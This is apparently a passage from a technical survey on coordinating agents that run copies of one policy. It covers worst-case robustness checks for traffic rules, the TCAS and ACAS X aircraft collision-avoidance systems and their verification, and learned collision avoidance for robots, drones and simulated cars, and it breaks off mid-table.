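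If an arrival is worth 1 and a lone train always arrives, the five shortest-path trains kept 67% of their solo value on average. Since $\alpha$ depends on the agent that loses most, it was at most 0.67.

The paper's main example is a two-by-two grid. A blue agent has to get from the northwest corner to the southeast, and a red agent has to make the opposite trip. Each earns 1 for arriving and 0 if they collide. Both have two equally short routes, one through the northeast corner and one through the southwest. If they choose the same corner, they collide there after one step.

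This is another form of the XOR game, because the agents succeed only if they choose different corners. Both routes are optimal for an agent alone, so solo planning gives no reason to prefer either. In the worst case both agents choose the same corner and earn nothing, so the environment is not $\alpha$-robust for any positive $\alpha$.

Suppose agents may move only clockwise. Blue has to go through the northeast and red through the southwest, so both arrive and $\alpha = 1$. The agents follow the same rule but take different routes because they start in different places. The rule makes neither route longer. A counterclockwise rule would work equally well, but all agents must use the same one. If blue went clockwise and red counterclockwise, they would meet in the northeast. Aviation has comparable rules that separate aircraft by altitude.

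### Checking the worst case

A solo problem can have many optimal policies, so testing one set of them is not enough to establish $\alpha$. Fernandez and colleagues check all of them at once:

1. Solve each agent's single-agent projection. This gives $E_i$ and a list of every action that is optimal for the agent in each state.
2. For each agent $i$, build a new MDP in which one controller chooses actions for everybody. It may use only actions from those lists, and its aim is to make agent $i$'s reward as low as possible.
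3. Solve this worst-case MDP. The reward that agent $i$ still receives is $F_i$.
4. Take the smallest ratio over all agents, $\alpha^* = \min_i F_i/E_i$.

In the two-by-two grid without a rule, the lists let blue start by moving east or south and red by moving north or west. The controller sends both to the northeast cell, where they collide, so $F_i = 0$. With the clockwise rule, each list contains only one move, so the controller cannot cause a collision.

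The check considers all agents' positions together, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of agents. In a grid with two rows of ten cells, each agent can be in one of the 20 cells, not yet entered, or finished, which makes 22 situations. Two agents have 484 combinations of situations, and ten have about 27 trillion. The designer needs to run the check only once for each rule and environment, whereas joint planning would require solving the larger problem to control the agents.

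A trained neural network also may not be exactly optimal, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it. Fernandez and colleagues show how to calculate a lower bound on $\alpha$ from approximate solutions, and suggest widening the lists to include actions slightly worse than optimal. This usually weakens the guarantee, because a wider list gives the controller more ways to cause harm.

### What a strict rule costs

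Fernandez and colleagues tested their method with two agents on grids two cells wide and of varying length. When moves always succeeded and each agent could travel along its own lane, $\alpha$ was 1 without any rule, whether the agents moved in the same or opposite directions. When the agents had to switch corners, $\alpha$ was low because they could change lanes anywhere. A clockwise rule that also made them change lanes as late as possible raised $\alpha$ to 1.

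When moves could fail and leave an agent in a neighbouring cell, no scenario reached 1. Agents that planned to stay apart could still collide.

The researchers then let agents choose between fast moves, which cost 1 but could slip, and slow moves, which cost 2 and never slipped. A rule requiring slow moves removed accidental collisions. It reduced the guaranteed cost for agents in opposite lanes when fast moves were unreliable. It also helped agents switching corners under the clockwise rule on short grids, but not on long ones, where they had to make many more slow moves. Without the clockwise rule, moving slowly only added to the cost, because the agents could still choose conflicting routes.

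A high $\alpha$ therefore does not by itself show that a rule is good. The reward an agent can count on under a rule is $\alpha E_i$, and a strict rule may raise $\alpha$ while lowering $E_i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict speed limit gives $\alpha = 1$ but reduces the solo value from 100 to 60. A looser limit with $\alpha = 0.7$ and a solo value of 95 would guarantee 66.5, compared with 60 under the strict limit. Agents may also disagree about which rule is best, since each has its own $E_i$. Fernandez and colleagues leave fairness to whoever sets the rule.

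The clockwise rule doesn't work on a single-track railway because there is no second route, so one train has to wait. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test of this case in which two trains meet on a small Flatland map. Its safety layer, which aims to prevent deadlock, can require one train to yield to the other.

How such a rule affects $\alpha$ depends on when it applies. Suppose a trip takes 20 steps, and letting another train through adds 10. If the train waits only when another is coming, its trip takes 20 steps alone and 30 when it meets another train, so it keeps two thirds of its solo performance. If a timetable always makes it wait for 10 steps, its trip takes 30 steps even when it is alone, and $\alpha$ is 1. The worst case is the same under both rules, but the first is faster on a quiet line. Fernandez and colleagues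 suggest a similar rule for their grids, under which agents slow down only when another is nearby. The timetable's advantage is that a train can follow it without detecting any other train.

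## Aircraft collision avoidance: one optimised table in every cockpit

Eastbound airliners fly at odd altitudes and westbound ones at even altitudes, and air traffic controllers separate aircraft whose paths still conflict. If both measures fail, an onboard system instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Large aircraft have carried one such system, TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), since the 1990s. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that engineers computed for one aircraft meeting one other. Every aircraft with the same version carries the same table, so this is a case of copy deployment, but engineers simulated millions of encounters between copies as part of the approval process.

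*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two systems work. TCAS follows a long list of hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in a straight line, as the ships' safety layer does, and checks whether the aircraft would come too close. If so, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then chooses the weakest advisory in that direction that still leaves enough vertical distance, such as 400 feet.

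As air traffic grew, TCAS gave more unnecessary alerts. Engineers struggled to reduce them because changing one rule could affect safety in ways that were hard to predict. For ACAS X, they specified what the system should avoid and used a computer to calculate the best advice.

### Computing the table

The engineers wrote the problem as a Markov decision process. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical advice, and its state has five parts:

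- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, $h$
- the aircraft's own vertical speed, $\dot h_0$
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, known as the intruder, $\dot h_1$
- the previous advisory, $a_{\text{prev}}$
- the time until the two aircraft are too close horizontally, $\tau$

Vertical advice cannot change the horizontal paths, so a single number, $\tau$, can represent all of the horizontal motion, which keeps the table small enough to compute. The actions are to give no advisory or to give one from a fixed list, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

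In this model, the intruder accelerates up or down at each step by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, whatever the first aircraft does. It does not run ACAS X. This random motion is the other agent's default behaviour, in the sense used for single-agent projections. The delay before the pilot responds is also random.

A near collision has a very large cost. Giving an advisory, strengthening it or reversing its direction each has a small cost, because unnecessary alerts distract pilots and make them trust the system less. If $x$ stands for the first four parts of the state, the expected cost of action $a$ with $\tau$ steps left is

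$$Q_\tau(x,a) = C(x,a) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\min_{a'} Q_{\tau-1}(x',a')$$

Here $C(x,a)$ is the immediate cost, and the sum is the average cost of the later steps, assuming the best action at each one. The computer divides altitudes and speeds into a grid and starts at $\tau = 0$, where the collision states are known. It then works backwards one step at a time, a method called dynamic programming, and stores $Q$ for every state and action.

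Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. If the chance of a near collision is 0.3% without an advisory and 0.1% with a climb, the expected penalty is 30 without an advisory and $10 + 10 = 20$ with a climb, so the system issues a climb advisory. If the chance without an advisory is only 0.15%, the expected penalty without one falls to 15, so the system issues no advisory.

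The resulting policy sometimes waits when an intruder approaches at almost the same altitude, because the intruder may soon drift above or below, making it clear whether to climb or descend. The system also issues no advisory just before an unavoidable collision, because none could help and each one carries a penalty.

In flight, the exact state is uncertain, so the system keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability. For each action, it averages the stored costs over these states, weighted by probability, and then chooses the action with the lowest average. This takes very little computation.

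### When two copies meet

An intruder that moves at random is a poor model of another aircraft with ACAS X, because that aircraft runs the same policy and responds to the same danger at about the same time. Simulations usually assume that a pilot reacts to an advisory after five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of $g$ and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. Twenty seconds after a climb advisory, an aircraft that was flying level is therefore about 340 feet higher. The pair gains about 670 feet of separation if the other aircraft descends in the same way, but none if it also climbs.

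Two copies often choose opposite directions without any help, because they observe the encounter from opposite sides. The higher aircraft finds the other below it and tends to climb, while the lower one tends to descend. The danger is greatest when they are at nearly the same altitude and small errors can change which aircraft appears to be higher.

Suppose each aircraft simply moves away from where it believes the other to be, and chooses the wrong direction with probability $p$, independently of the other. They then both climb or both descend with probability

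$$2p(1-p)$$

With a true difference of 50 feet and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 50 feet, $p$ is about 16%, and the two aircraft choose the same direction in about 27% of encounters. If they are at exactly the same altitude, they do so in 50% of encounters, as in the XOR game. A better estimate of the intruder's altitude would reduce the problem but could not remove it.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

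TCAS and ACAS X solve this problem by exchanging messages. Each aircraft has a Mode S radio transponder with a unique address. Katz and colleagues call the aircraft with the lower address the leader and the other the follower. The leader chooses its action and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the follower may then choose any action that obeys it. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses the term "master" for the leader.

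In TCAS, the two aircraft usually detect the danger at slightly different moments. The first to detect it, whether its address is lower or higher, picks a direction and announces it, and the second normally picks the opposite one. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher address reverses. If the encounter later develops unexpectedly, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse its direction, and the other must then reverse too.

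The address does the work of the agent identifiers used with shared policies, but the table does not need it as an input. ACAS X adds the other aircraft's message to the stored costs at run time:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \Big[\sum_x b(x)\,Q(x,a) + \lambda(a)\Big]$$

Here $x$ includes $\tau$, $b(x)$ is the probability of state $x$, and $\lambda(a)$ is an added penalty for action $a$. After a "do not climb" message, $\lambda$ is very large for every climb advisory, so the follower picks the best of the remaining actions. This lets the engineers break the tie without recomputing the table. They use a similar penalty to discourage descents close to the ground.

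Two aircraft should always move in opposite directions when they avoid each other vertically, but the correct turns depend on how they meet. Aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal advice as well, so its engineers computed a second table using a similar Markov decision process whose actions are the possible messages. The leader looks up its own maneuver in one table and the message to send in the other.

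### Risk with one system and with two

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its advice. Two systems that each failed independently one time in eight would both fail one time in 64, so the second copy adds about as much protection as the first.

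Running copies of one policy made ships in the Singapore Strait less safe. With aircraft, however, either system can resolve most conflicts alone, and the messages between the two systems keep their manoeuvres from cancelling each other out. The two factors do not show how much of the benefit comes from these messages.

Researchers estimate such risks by simulation, because real near collisions are too rare. The usual definition of a near collision is that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Fewer than one in ten is an actual collision. The standard measure is the risk ratio:

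$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{near collisions with the system}}{\text{near collisions without it}}$$

The top line includes near collisions that the system failed to prevent and any that its own advice caused.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS. The researchers took close encounters from 12 million flight hours of European radar data and removed the effect of recorded TCAS advisories. They fitted a statistical model to these encounters and used it to generate 9 million new ones, all close enough horizontally to become near collisions. They simulated the encounters with each system, with either one or both aircraft equipped.

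| Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all simulated encounters | About 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped | Under 0.2% | Under 0.2% |
| Advisories in recorded encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close recorded encounters without an advisory to change course | 2 of 86 | 13 of 86 |

Of the roughly 2,280 near collisions that would have occurred between two equipped aircraft, about four remained with either system. When only one aircraft had a system, the risk ratio, estimated roughly from the totals, was about 12% for TCAS, close to the factor of 8 above, and 9–10% for ACAS Xa. These simulations assume that pilots follow the advice. Because the risk from the logic is so low, EUROCONTROL considers pilots who ignore advisories, and even electronic failures, to be larger dangers.

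ACAS Xa gave far fewer alerts without reducing overall safety. It also gave no alert in more of the very close encounters, all of which involved aircraft converging very slowly. EUROCONTROL found that this did not substantially raise the risk of collision, but recommends telling pilots about it.

In the simulations, two aircraft with ACAS Xa had more near collisions than two with TCAS at altitudes between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. To measure this small difference, the researchers simulated 6.6 million encounters between equipped aircraft in this band, eleven times as many as in any other. They traced the problem to encounters in which both aircraft were climbing or both were descending, where ACAS Xa sometimes issued a level-off instruction that took one aircraft through the other's altitude. Between two equipped aircraft, this happened only when the leader ran ACAS Xa. It also happened in encounters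 with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system, so the interaction between two copies was not its only cause.

Aircraft with ACAS X will also meet aircraft with TCAS for many years. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added ACAS Xa to the international standards for civil aviation, with effect from November 2022. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has prepared rules that let aeroplanes carry either system. EUROCONTROL therefore simulated pairs in which one aircraft had ACAS X and the other had TCAS. When intruders broadcast their position, the overall risk for these mixed pairs did not differ significantly from the risk for two aircraft with TCAS.

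*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier American simulations, in which ACAS Xa also outperformed TCAS. It reduced the probability of a near collision by 17–54% on three sets of encounters and roughly halved the number of alerts on another.

### Searching for encounters that defeat the system

Random simulation is inefficient for studying the few failures that remain, so Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for them in ACAS X. The learner controls the random numbers that determine how the simulated pilots fly when they have no advisory to follow. It gains reward for causing a near collision and loses more reward the farther apart the aircraft pass. It also loses reward for unlikely behaviour, so it searches for the most probable way to make the system fail.

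All aircraft in these tests carried identical prototypes of ACAS X and could exchange coordination messages. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched each one for a failure, so the result does not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time.

Most failures had several causes. In one case, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing towards the other aircraft from below. The system reversed its advice, but the pilot's second response also came too late. In other cases, pilots first maneuvered against the advice, or a level aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another just before they passed.

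Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not, starting from 2,700 situations in each direction. They found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. The 28 came from 10 starting situations, and the 39 from 22. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X alerts later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

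With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some came from the coordination messages, which only settle directions between two aircraft at a time. If A tells B to stay below A, B tells C to stay below B, and C tells A to stay below C, each pair has agreed on opposite directions, but no arrangement of the three can satisfy all the messages.

When three aircraft meet, one that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the other two pass above and below it. In the failures that Lee and colleagues found, all three received conflicting messages, so the system gave them the same vertical speed and they flew towards each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it. Ranking the aircraft by address and assigning them the top, middle and bottom positions would prevent the problem, but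 it could force aircraft to cross each other's altitudes.

ACAS X also has to combine the advice for several intruders. It looks up the cost of each action for each intruder separately, then chooses the action whose highest cost is lowest. If there are two intruders, one on each side and equally close, turning either way may be equally bad, so the system may advise no turn. This method lets engineers use a table computed for one intruder, but each lookup still leaves out how the intruders will react to one another.

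### What the proofs cover

Simulation and searching can't rule out other failures. A mathematical proof could, but the ACAS X table has about 29 million regions between grid points, which lead to at least half a trillion cases, too many to check one by one. Researchers instead prove in which situations a given advisory is safe, then compare the table's advice with those situations.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat an encounter as a game between two pilots. Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flew in a straight line. In the game, the intruder can change its vertical speed or, in some versions, its horizontal direction, and it may do so in the worst possible way. The pilot avoiding the intruder must choose an acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do.

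For each version of the game, Cleaveland and colleagues prove that if the aircraft's positions and speeds meet stated conditions, the first pilot always has some maneuver that avoids a near collision. They do not prove that ACAS X keeps every encounter within these conditions. And because they prove only that a safe maneuver exists, a pilot could follow the advisory in a different way and still be in danger.

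The proofs assume a limit on the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy could guarantee escape from a much more agile aircraft. They allow any maneuver within that limit, so they also cover an intruder that carries ACAS X, and they do not depend on coordination messages. The worst-case test is cautious, so an advisory may fail it even though it would be safe against a copy that moves the opposite way.

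Some researchers have compressed the ACAS X table into neural networks, which take up less memory but may give different advice from the table in some situations. These networks became one of the first test cases for methods that prove properties of neural networks. For example, these methods can check that a network always recommends climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below.

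### Conditions that make the problem easier

ACAS X rarely has to deal with many aircraft at once. Less than 1% of the advisories observed in Europe or the United States are against two intruders at the same time. EUROCONTROL knows of only one case with three intruders, and all the aircraft were military. It had too few records to model such encounters in Europe, so it relied on American tests. A group of robots at a busy crossing could face several neighbours all the time, which could make circular messages a common problem.

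Coordination also requires every aircraft to use compatible equipment. International standards ensure this for airliners, but many small aircraft have no collision-avoidance system, and some have no transponder. General aviation in the United States, mostly small private aircraft, has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, compared with about one per 650 million for passenger jets worldwide. Katz and colleagues attribute the gap partly to missing equipment, but also to dense traffic around airports and to pilots who rely on seeing each other.

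Pilots are another source of uncertainty. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the crew of one followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Under current procedures, pilots should follow the system when the two conflict. EUROCONTROL tested encounters in which one of the two pilots ignored the system's advice, and found up to 47% fewer near collisions with ACAS Xa than with TCAS.

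Some collisions also happen where the system gives no advice. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. TCAS worked as designed, but below about 1,000 feet, where a maneuver could itself be dangerous, it does not tell pilots to climb or descend.

Finally, ACAS X handles only the last minute before a possible collision. Altitude rules and controllers resolve most conflicts long before then, and the pilots return the aircraft to its course afterwards. An unmanned aircraft may have to return to its course by itself without creating a new conflict, and Katz and colleagues list automatic return as work still under way.

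## Mobile robots and simulated cars trained among their own copies

Aircraft with ACAS X seldom meet more than one other aircraft at a time, and they agree by radio which one climbs. Robots in a busy corridor may have to avoid several neighbours at once without radio coordination. With parameter sharing, the main alternative to copying a finished policy, robots practise avoiding each other during training. Researchers developed this approach for mobile robots between about 2016 and 2019 and compared it with a hand-written rule that also assumes every robot behaves alike.

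### Each robot makes half the correction

The rule is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011. Each robot observes its neighbours' positions, velocities and sizes, then chooses its next velocity assuming that they also follow ORCA.

Suppose robots $i$ and $j$ will touch within the next few seconds if they keep their velocities $v_i$ and $v_j$. ORCA finds the smallest change $u$ in their relative velocity $v_i - v_j$ that would prevent the contact. Each robot then makes at least half of that change. If $n$ is the direction of $u$, the new velocities $v_i'$ and $v_j'$ must satisfy

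$$\left(v_i' - v_i - \tfrac{u}{2}\right)\cdot n \ge 0, \qquad \left(v_j' - v_j + \tfrac{u}{2}\right)\cdot (-n) \ge 0$$

Adding the two conditions shows that the relative velocity changes by at least $u$ in the direction $n$, which is enough to avoid the contact.

Suppose the two hospital robots, each half a metre across, approach head-on in a wide corridor from five metres apart, each at one metre per second. To avoid colliding, they need a sideways relative velocity of about 0.2 metres per second, so each moves aside at 0.1. When they pass 2.5 seconds later, each has moved 25 centimetres and they just clear each other. If only one robot follows the rule, it still moves 25 centimetres and they collide. If each made the whole correction, they would swerve twice as far as necessary and might then swing back towards each other.

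With several neighbours, a robot has one such condition for each. Of the velocities that meet all the conditions, it picks the one closest to the velocity it would prefer if alone. The two halves add up to $u$ only if both robots calculate the same $u$. If measurement errors make them disagree about which side to pass on, they can move the same way, like two aircraft that both climb.

### Steering from laser scans

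ORCA needs precise information about every neighbour, but real sensors make errors. In *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Fan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to steer a robot directly from laser readings. The network's inputs are the robot's last three scans, the position of its goal and its velocity. Each scan measures 512 distances, up to four metres, across the half-circle in front of the robot. Differences between the three scans can reveal whether a shape is moving, although shapes are not labelled as robots or walls. The robots cannot reverse, because the scanner does not cover the area behind them.

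A robot gains 15 points for reaching its goal and 2.5 for each metre of progress, and loses 15 for touching another robot or an obstacle. A collision cancels the reward for six metres of progress. All robots run the same network, which PPO trains on their combined experience. Training began with 20 robots in open space and continued with 58 robots across seven scenarios, most with obstacles. The training took 12 hours on one desktop computer.

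For the main test, the researchers spaced robots evenly around a circle and sent each to the opposite side, so they all had to cross the middle. They compared the policy with a version of ORCA for wheeled robots, which received exact positions and velocities from the simulator, and with a network trained to imitate examples. The table shows the share of robots that arrived in time without touching anything.

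| Robots | Trained among copies | ORCA version | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 71% |
| 15 | 100% | 81% | Not reported |
| 20 | 96.5% | 78% | Not reported |

Each test had 50 runs, so with 20 robots the learned policy's success rate of 96.5% per robot means it failed on 35 of 1,000 journeys. If all of these failures were collisions between two robots, as many as 17 of the 50 runs, about a third, could have included a collision.

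The policy from the first training stage had trained among 20 copies, but it failed when two groups of robots had to swap places in a narrow corridor with obstacles. Only the policy that had also trained in the more varied scenarios got both groups through. The ORCA version failed too, because it needs a separate planner to guide it around obstacles.

Long and colleagues also sent 100 robots across a large circle without further training. They show the robots' paths in a figure but report no success or collision rate for this test. It shows that a policy trained with at most 58 robots can run on 100, but not how reliably.

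*Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, describes moving the policy to real robots that were square and twice as large as the simulated ones. Because a learned policy is not guaranteed to be safe, the researchers combined it with ordinary controllers. A robot uses a simple controller in easy surroundings, the learned policy in complex ones, and a cautious safety policy in an emergency.

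### Training on two robots and adding constraints for more

Training dozens of robots together takes a lot of simulation. *Reciprocal Collision Avoidance for General Nonlinear Agents using Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2019) trains a policy with only two agents and uses ORCA to extend it to larger groups. The agents move like cars, so the policy controls steering and acceleration. During training, both agents run the same network, which learns from the experience of both. The network has only 450 parameters, and training took 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

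In a larger group, the policy considers one neighbour at a time and proposes an action $a^{i,j}$ for each neighbour $j$. The program then takes a weighted average:

$$a^{i,\text{comb}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, a^{i,j}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger for neighbours that are close or approaching fast. Averaging can produce a bad compromise. If the robot needs to turn right to avoid a neighbour on the left and turn left to avoid one on the right, the average may send it straight ahead into a third neighbour.

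The program therefore corrects the average by choosing the closest action that meets ORCA's conditions:

$$a^i = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a^{i,\text{comb}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_i(A_v a + b_v) + b_i \ge 0$$

The expression $A_v a + b_v$ is an estimate of the velocity that action $a$ will produce, and $A_i$ and $b_i$ contain the ORCA conditions for all nearby agents. The program also keeps steering and acceleration within the vehicle's limits. In a test with 24 agents, the average would have driven one agent forward and to the left into a neighbour, but the correction made it brake and turn right.

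The layer on the Singapore ships assumes that neighbours hold their course, whereas ORCA assumes that they make half the correction, so ORCA suits a group in which every agent runs a copy. Its guarantee holds only if the velocity estimate is exact and some action satisfies every condition. A car's motion is not exactly linear, so Li and colleagues suggest treating each agent as slightly larger than it is. In a dense crowd, however, there may be no action that satisfies every condition.

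An earlier method, developed by Yu Fan Chen and colleagues in 2017, also trained on pairs of agents. It estimated the value of each action against each neighbour separately, then chose the action whose lowest value across neighbours was highest. ACAS X handles several intruders in the same way.

Li and colleagues tested groups of up to 42 agents. Their agents also passed through a three-agent arrangement in which ORCA alone is known to get stuck. The paper shows smooth paths without collisions but gives no collision rates over repeated runs. It also includes no test of how often the agents would collide without the ORCA conditions.

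### Groups larger than those in training

*Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports collision rates for larger groups. Its policy learned by imitating four agents run by an expert policy that could observe every agent, not by training among its own copies. Each agent running the trained policy observes only its nearest neighbour, but the agents exchange short learned messages.

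With four agents, 97% arrived and 3% collided. With eight, and no further training, 92% arrived and 6% collided. If these rates count agents and each collision involved two, about 6% of the four-agent runs and 24% of the eight-agent runs had a collision. A fixed risk of 1% per pair predicts almost the same figures, because four agents form six pairs and eight form 28. The policy may have avoided each neighbour equally well in both groups, with more collisions in the larger group only because it had more pairs. The test covered only ten scenarios with four random seeds each, so the match could be partly luck.

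The messages affected the collision rate more than group size did. A version without them had a collision rate of 69% with four agents and 47% with eight. When two agents ignored everyone else, the full policy's collision rate rose to 19% at both sizes. Its agents still avoided many collisions with the uncooperative agents, but they did much better when everyone ran the same policy.

In *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one drone policy in groups of 10 to 100. They trained separate networks for tasks such as racing and flying in formation, froze them, and trained a small network to blend their outputs. Each drone tracks only its six nearest neighbours, so its input does not grow with the swarm. In simulated flights past 10 to 50 obstacles, the policy succeeded 96–100% of the time at every swarm size. The success rate of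 one hand-written method fell below 10% in crowded conditions.

Each drone's reward has two parts. A cost $c_i$ covers drone $i$'s task and fixed obstacles, and a cost $c_{ij}$ covers its position and motion relative to neighbour $j$. With $n$ neighbours, the reward is

$$r_i = -c_i - \frac{c_{i1} + c_{i2} + \dots + c_{in}}{n}$$

Averaging keeps the reward on a similar scale in sparse and dense swarms, but it also makes a dangerously close pass count for less when a drone has many other neighbours at a safe distance.

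The trained drones gave more weight to neighbours they were about to hit. A drone also gave more weight to a neighbour that was about to hit an obstacle, even when the drone itself was safe. This could help it prepare for the neighbour's swerve, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether it prevents collisions. Their real flights used up to 16 drones. During a race at up to two metres per second, the gap between drones shrank almost to five centimetres, the distance the researchers count as a collision.

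### Refining a policy that began alone

Training can also begin with a finished single-agent policy and continue among its copies. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar (2026) trained small simulated robots this way to explore a corridor using only a camera. One network compresses each image to 32 numbers, and a second uses those numbers to choose between driving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping.

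The first stage used 45,225 images from a single robot, each labelled with the correct command, to train the policy to avoid walls and other fixed obstacles. The researchers then retrained the image network on pictures taken with several robots in the corridor, so that it could also represent other robots.

In the second stage, four robots ran copies of the policy together. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program created 32 variants of the steering network and ran each on all four robots. It used the variants with the highest reward to produce the next round's variants. The researchers compared the cross-entropy method, which centres the next variants on the average of the best ones, with CMA-ES, which also learns which parameters to change together.

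A robot earned 5 points for each step forward and lost 10 for a collision, so two steps forward would offset one crash. Any collision also ended the training episode for all four robots, which was a stronger deterrent because none of them could earn any more reward. In pilot runs, a smaller collision penalty made the robots reckless, and a smaller penalty for stopping made them stand still.

In tests with four robots in the training corridor, at least two robots were touching 2.7% of the time with the cross-entropy policy, 2.4% with the CMA-ES policy, and 4.7% with a hand-written controller that used a laser scanner. Díez and Aznar never ran copies of the unrefined policy as a group, so these figures do not measure the gain from refinement. The rewards during training do not measure it either, because the episodes grew from 500 to 4,500 steps and longer episodes allow more reward.

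The researchers then tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 robots in a new corridor with a narrow passage. The table gives the share of time with contact between robots. The predictions assume that each pair has the same small chance of contact as the pair in the two-robot test, independently of other pairs.

| Robots | Pairs | Cross-entropy | Prediction from two robots | CMA-ES | Laser controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
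| 2 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.45% | 0.37% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.78% | 0.78% | 2.06% | 1.86% |
| 8 | 28 | 4.35% | 3.6% | 11.29% | 6.81% |
| 16 | 120 | 15.95% | 14.5% | 34.57% | 20.25% |

With the cross-entropy policy, two robots touched for about two seconds in a 28-minute test, while in a group of 16, at least two robots were touching for more than four minutes of the test. Nearly all of this increase comes from the larger number of pairs that can collide. Larger groups also explored more of the corridor, so a score based only on exploration would rank the largest group best.

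The 16 robots also cleared traffic jams without exchanging messages. Díez and Aznar attribute this to small differences in the robots' positions, which give identical policies different camera images and so lead to different actions. But robots in these tests could keep moving after a collision, so collisions may also have helped clear the jams.

How much the robots explored depended heavily on whether they could continue after a collision. In the original 22-section corridor, robots using the cross-entropy policy explored an average of 20.4 sections when they could continue and 11.5 when a collision stopped them permanently. The average for the more cautious CMA-ES policy fell from 19.4 to 13.6, so it did worse than the cross-entropy policy when robots could continue but better when they could not.

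### Cars that learn from each other's mistakes

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their cars in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many traffic scenes in parallel on a graphics card. The scenes come from recordings published by Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Each car starts where a real vehicle did and has nine seconds to reach the place where that vehicle ended up. Copies of the policy, rather than the recordings, control the moving cars, so a car that swerves can cause its neighbours to brake.

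Each car chooses one of seven accelerations and one of 13 steering angles ten times a second. It observes its neighbours' current positions, directions and speeds but has no memory of earlier steps. The simulation has no traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists. Each car disappears when it reaches its goal, so the test doesn't measure whether cars that had arrived would get in the way of the rest.

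The researchers trained the policy for a day on one graphics card, then tested it on 10,000 new scenes. On average per scene, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Policies trained on at least 10,000 scenes did about as well on new scenes as on their training scenes.

These averages include cars that only had to stay where they were. Leaving them out raised the collision rate on training scenes from 0.38% to 0.5%. At that rate, a car crashes about once in 200 nine-second trips, or once per half hour of driving. Although few individual cars failed, about 9% of the test scenes had at least one car that crashed, left the road or failed to arrive.

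Cornelisse and colleagues compare their policy with leading models that imitate recorded traffic, and report at least a fifteenfold reduction in collisions and off-road driving. They say the imitation models have collisions in 5–6% of scenes. If that is the share of scenes with any collision, the comparable figure for their own policy is higher than 0.44%, which is an average share of cars, and could be up to 9%. The imitation models were also designed for a different purpose, reproducing human driving. The study has no policy trained with only one controlled car, so it doesn't show how much of the low collision rate comes from training among copies.

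The remaining collisions happened mostly at junctions, on fast roads and in crowds, where one car had to let another go first. Cars with distant goals also tried to squeeze past others to arrive in time.

The simulated cars also had trouble with unusual manoeuvres such as U-turns and reversing, which fewer than 2% of the recorded cars made. When the researchers moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of cars that arrived fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the collision rate rose from zero to 10%. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those scenes restored arrivals to 100%, but the researchers tested the result on the same scenes, so it may not carry over to other turns.

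### What a simulated crash teaches

GPUDrive has three settings for handling a crash: "ignore", "remove" and "stop". Cornelisse and colleagues used "ignore" for their results and discuss how each setting affects learning. The table adds what someone who looks only at the scores could miss under each setting.

| Setting | What happens | What it teaches | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
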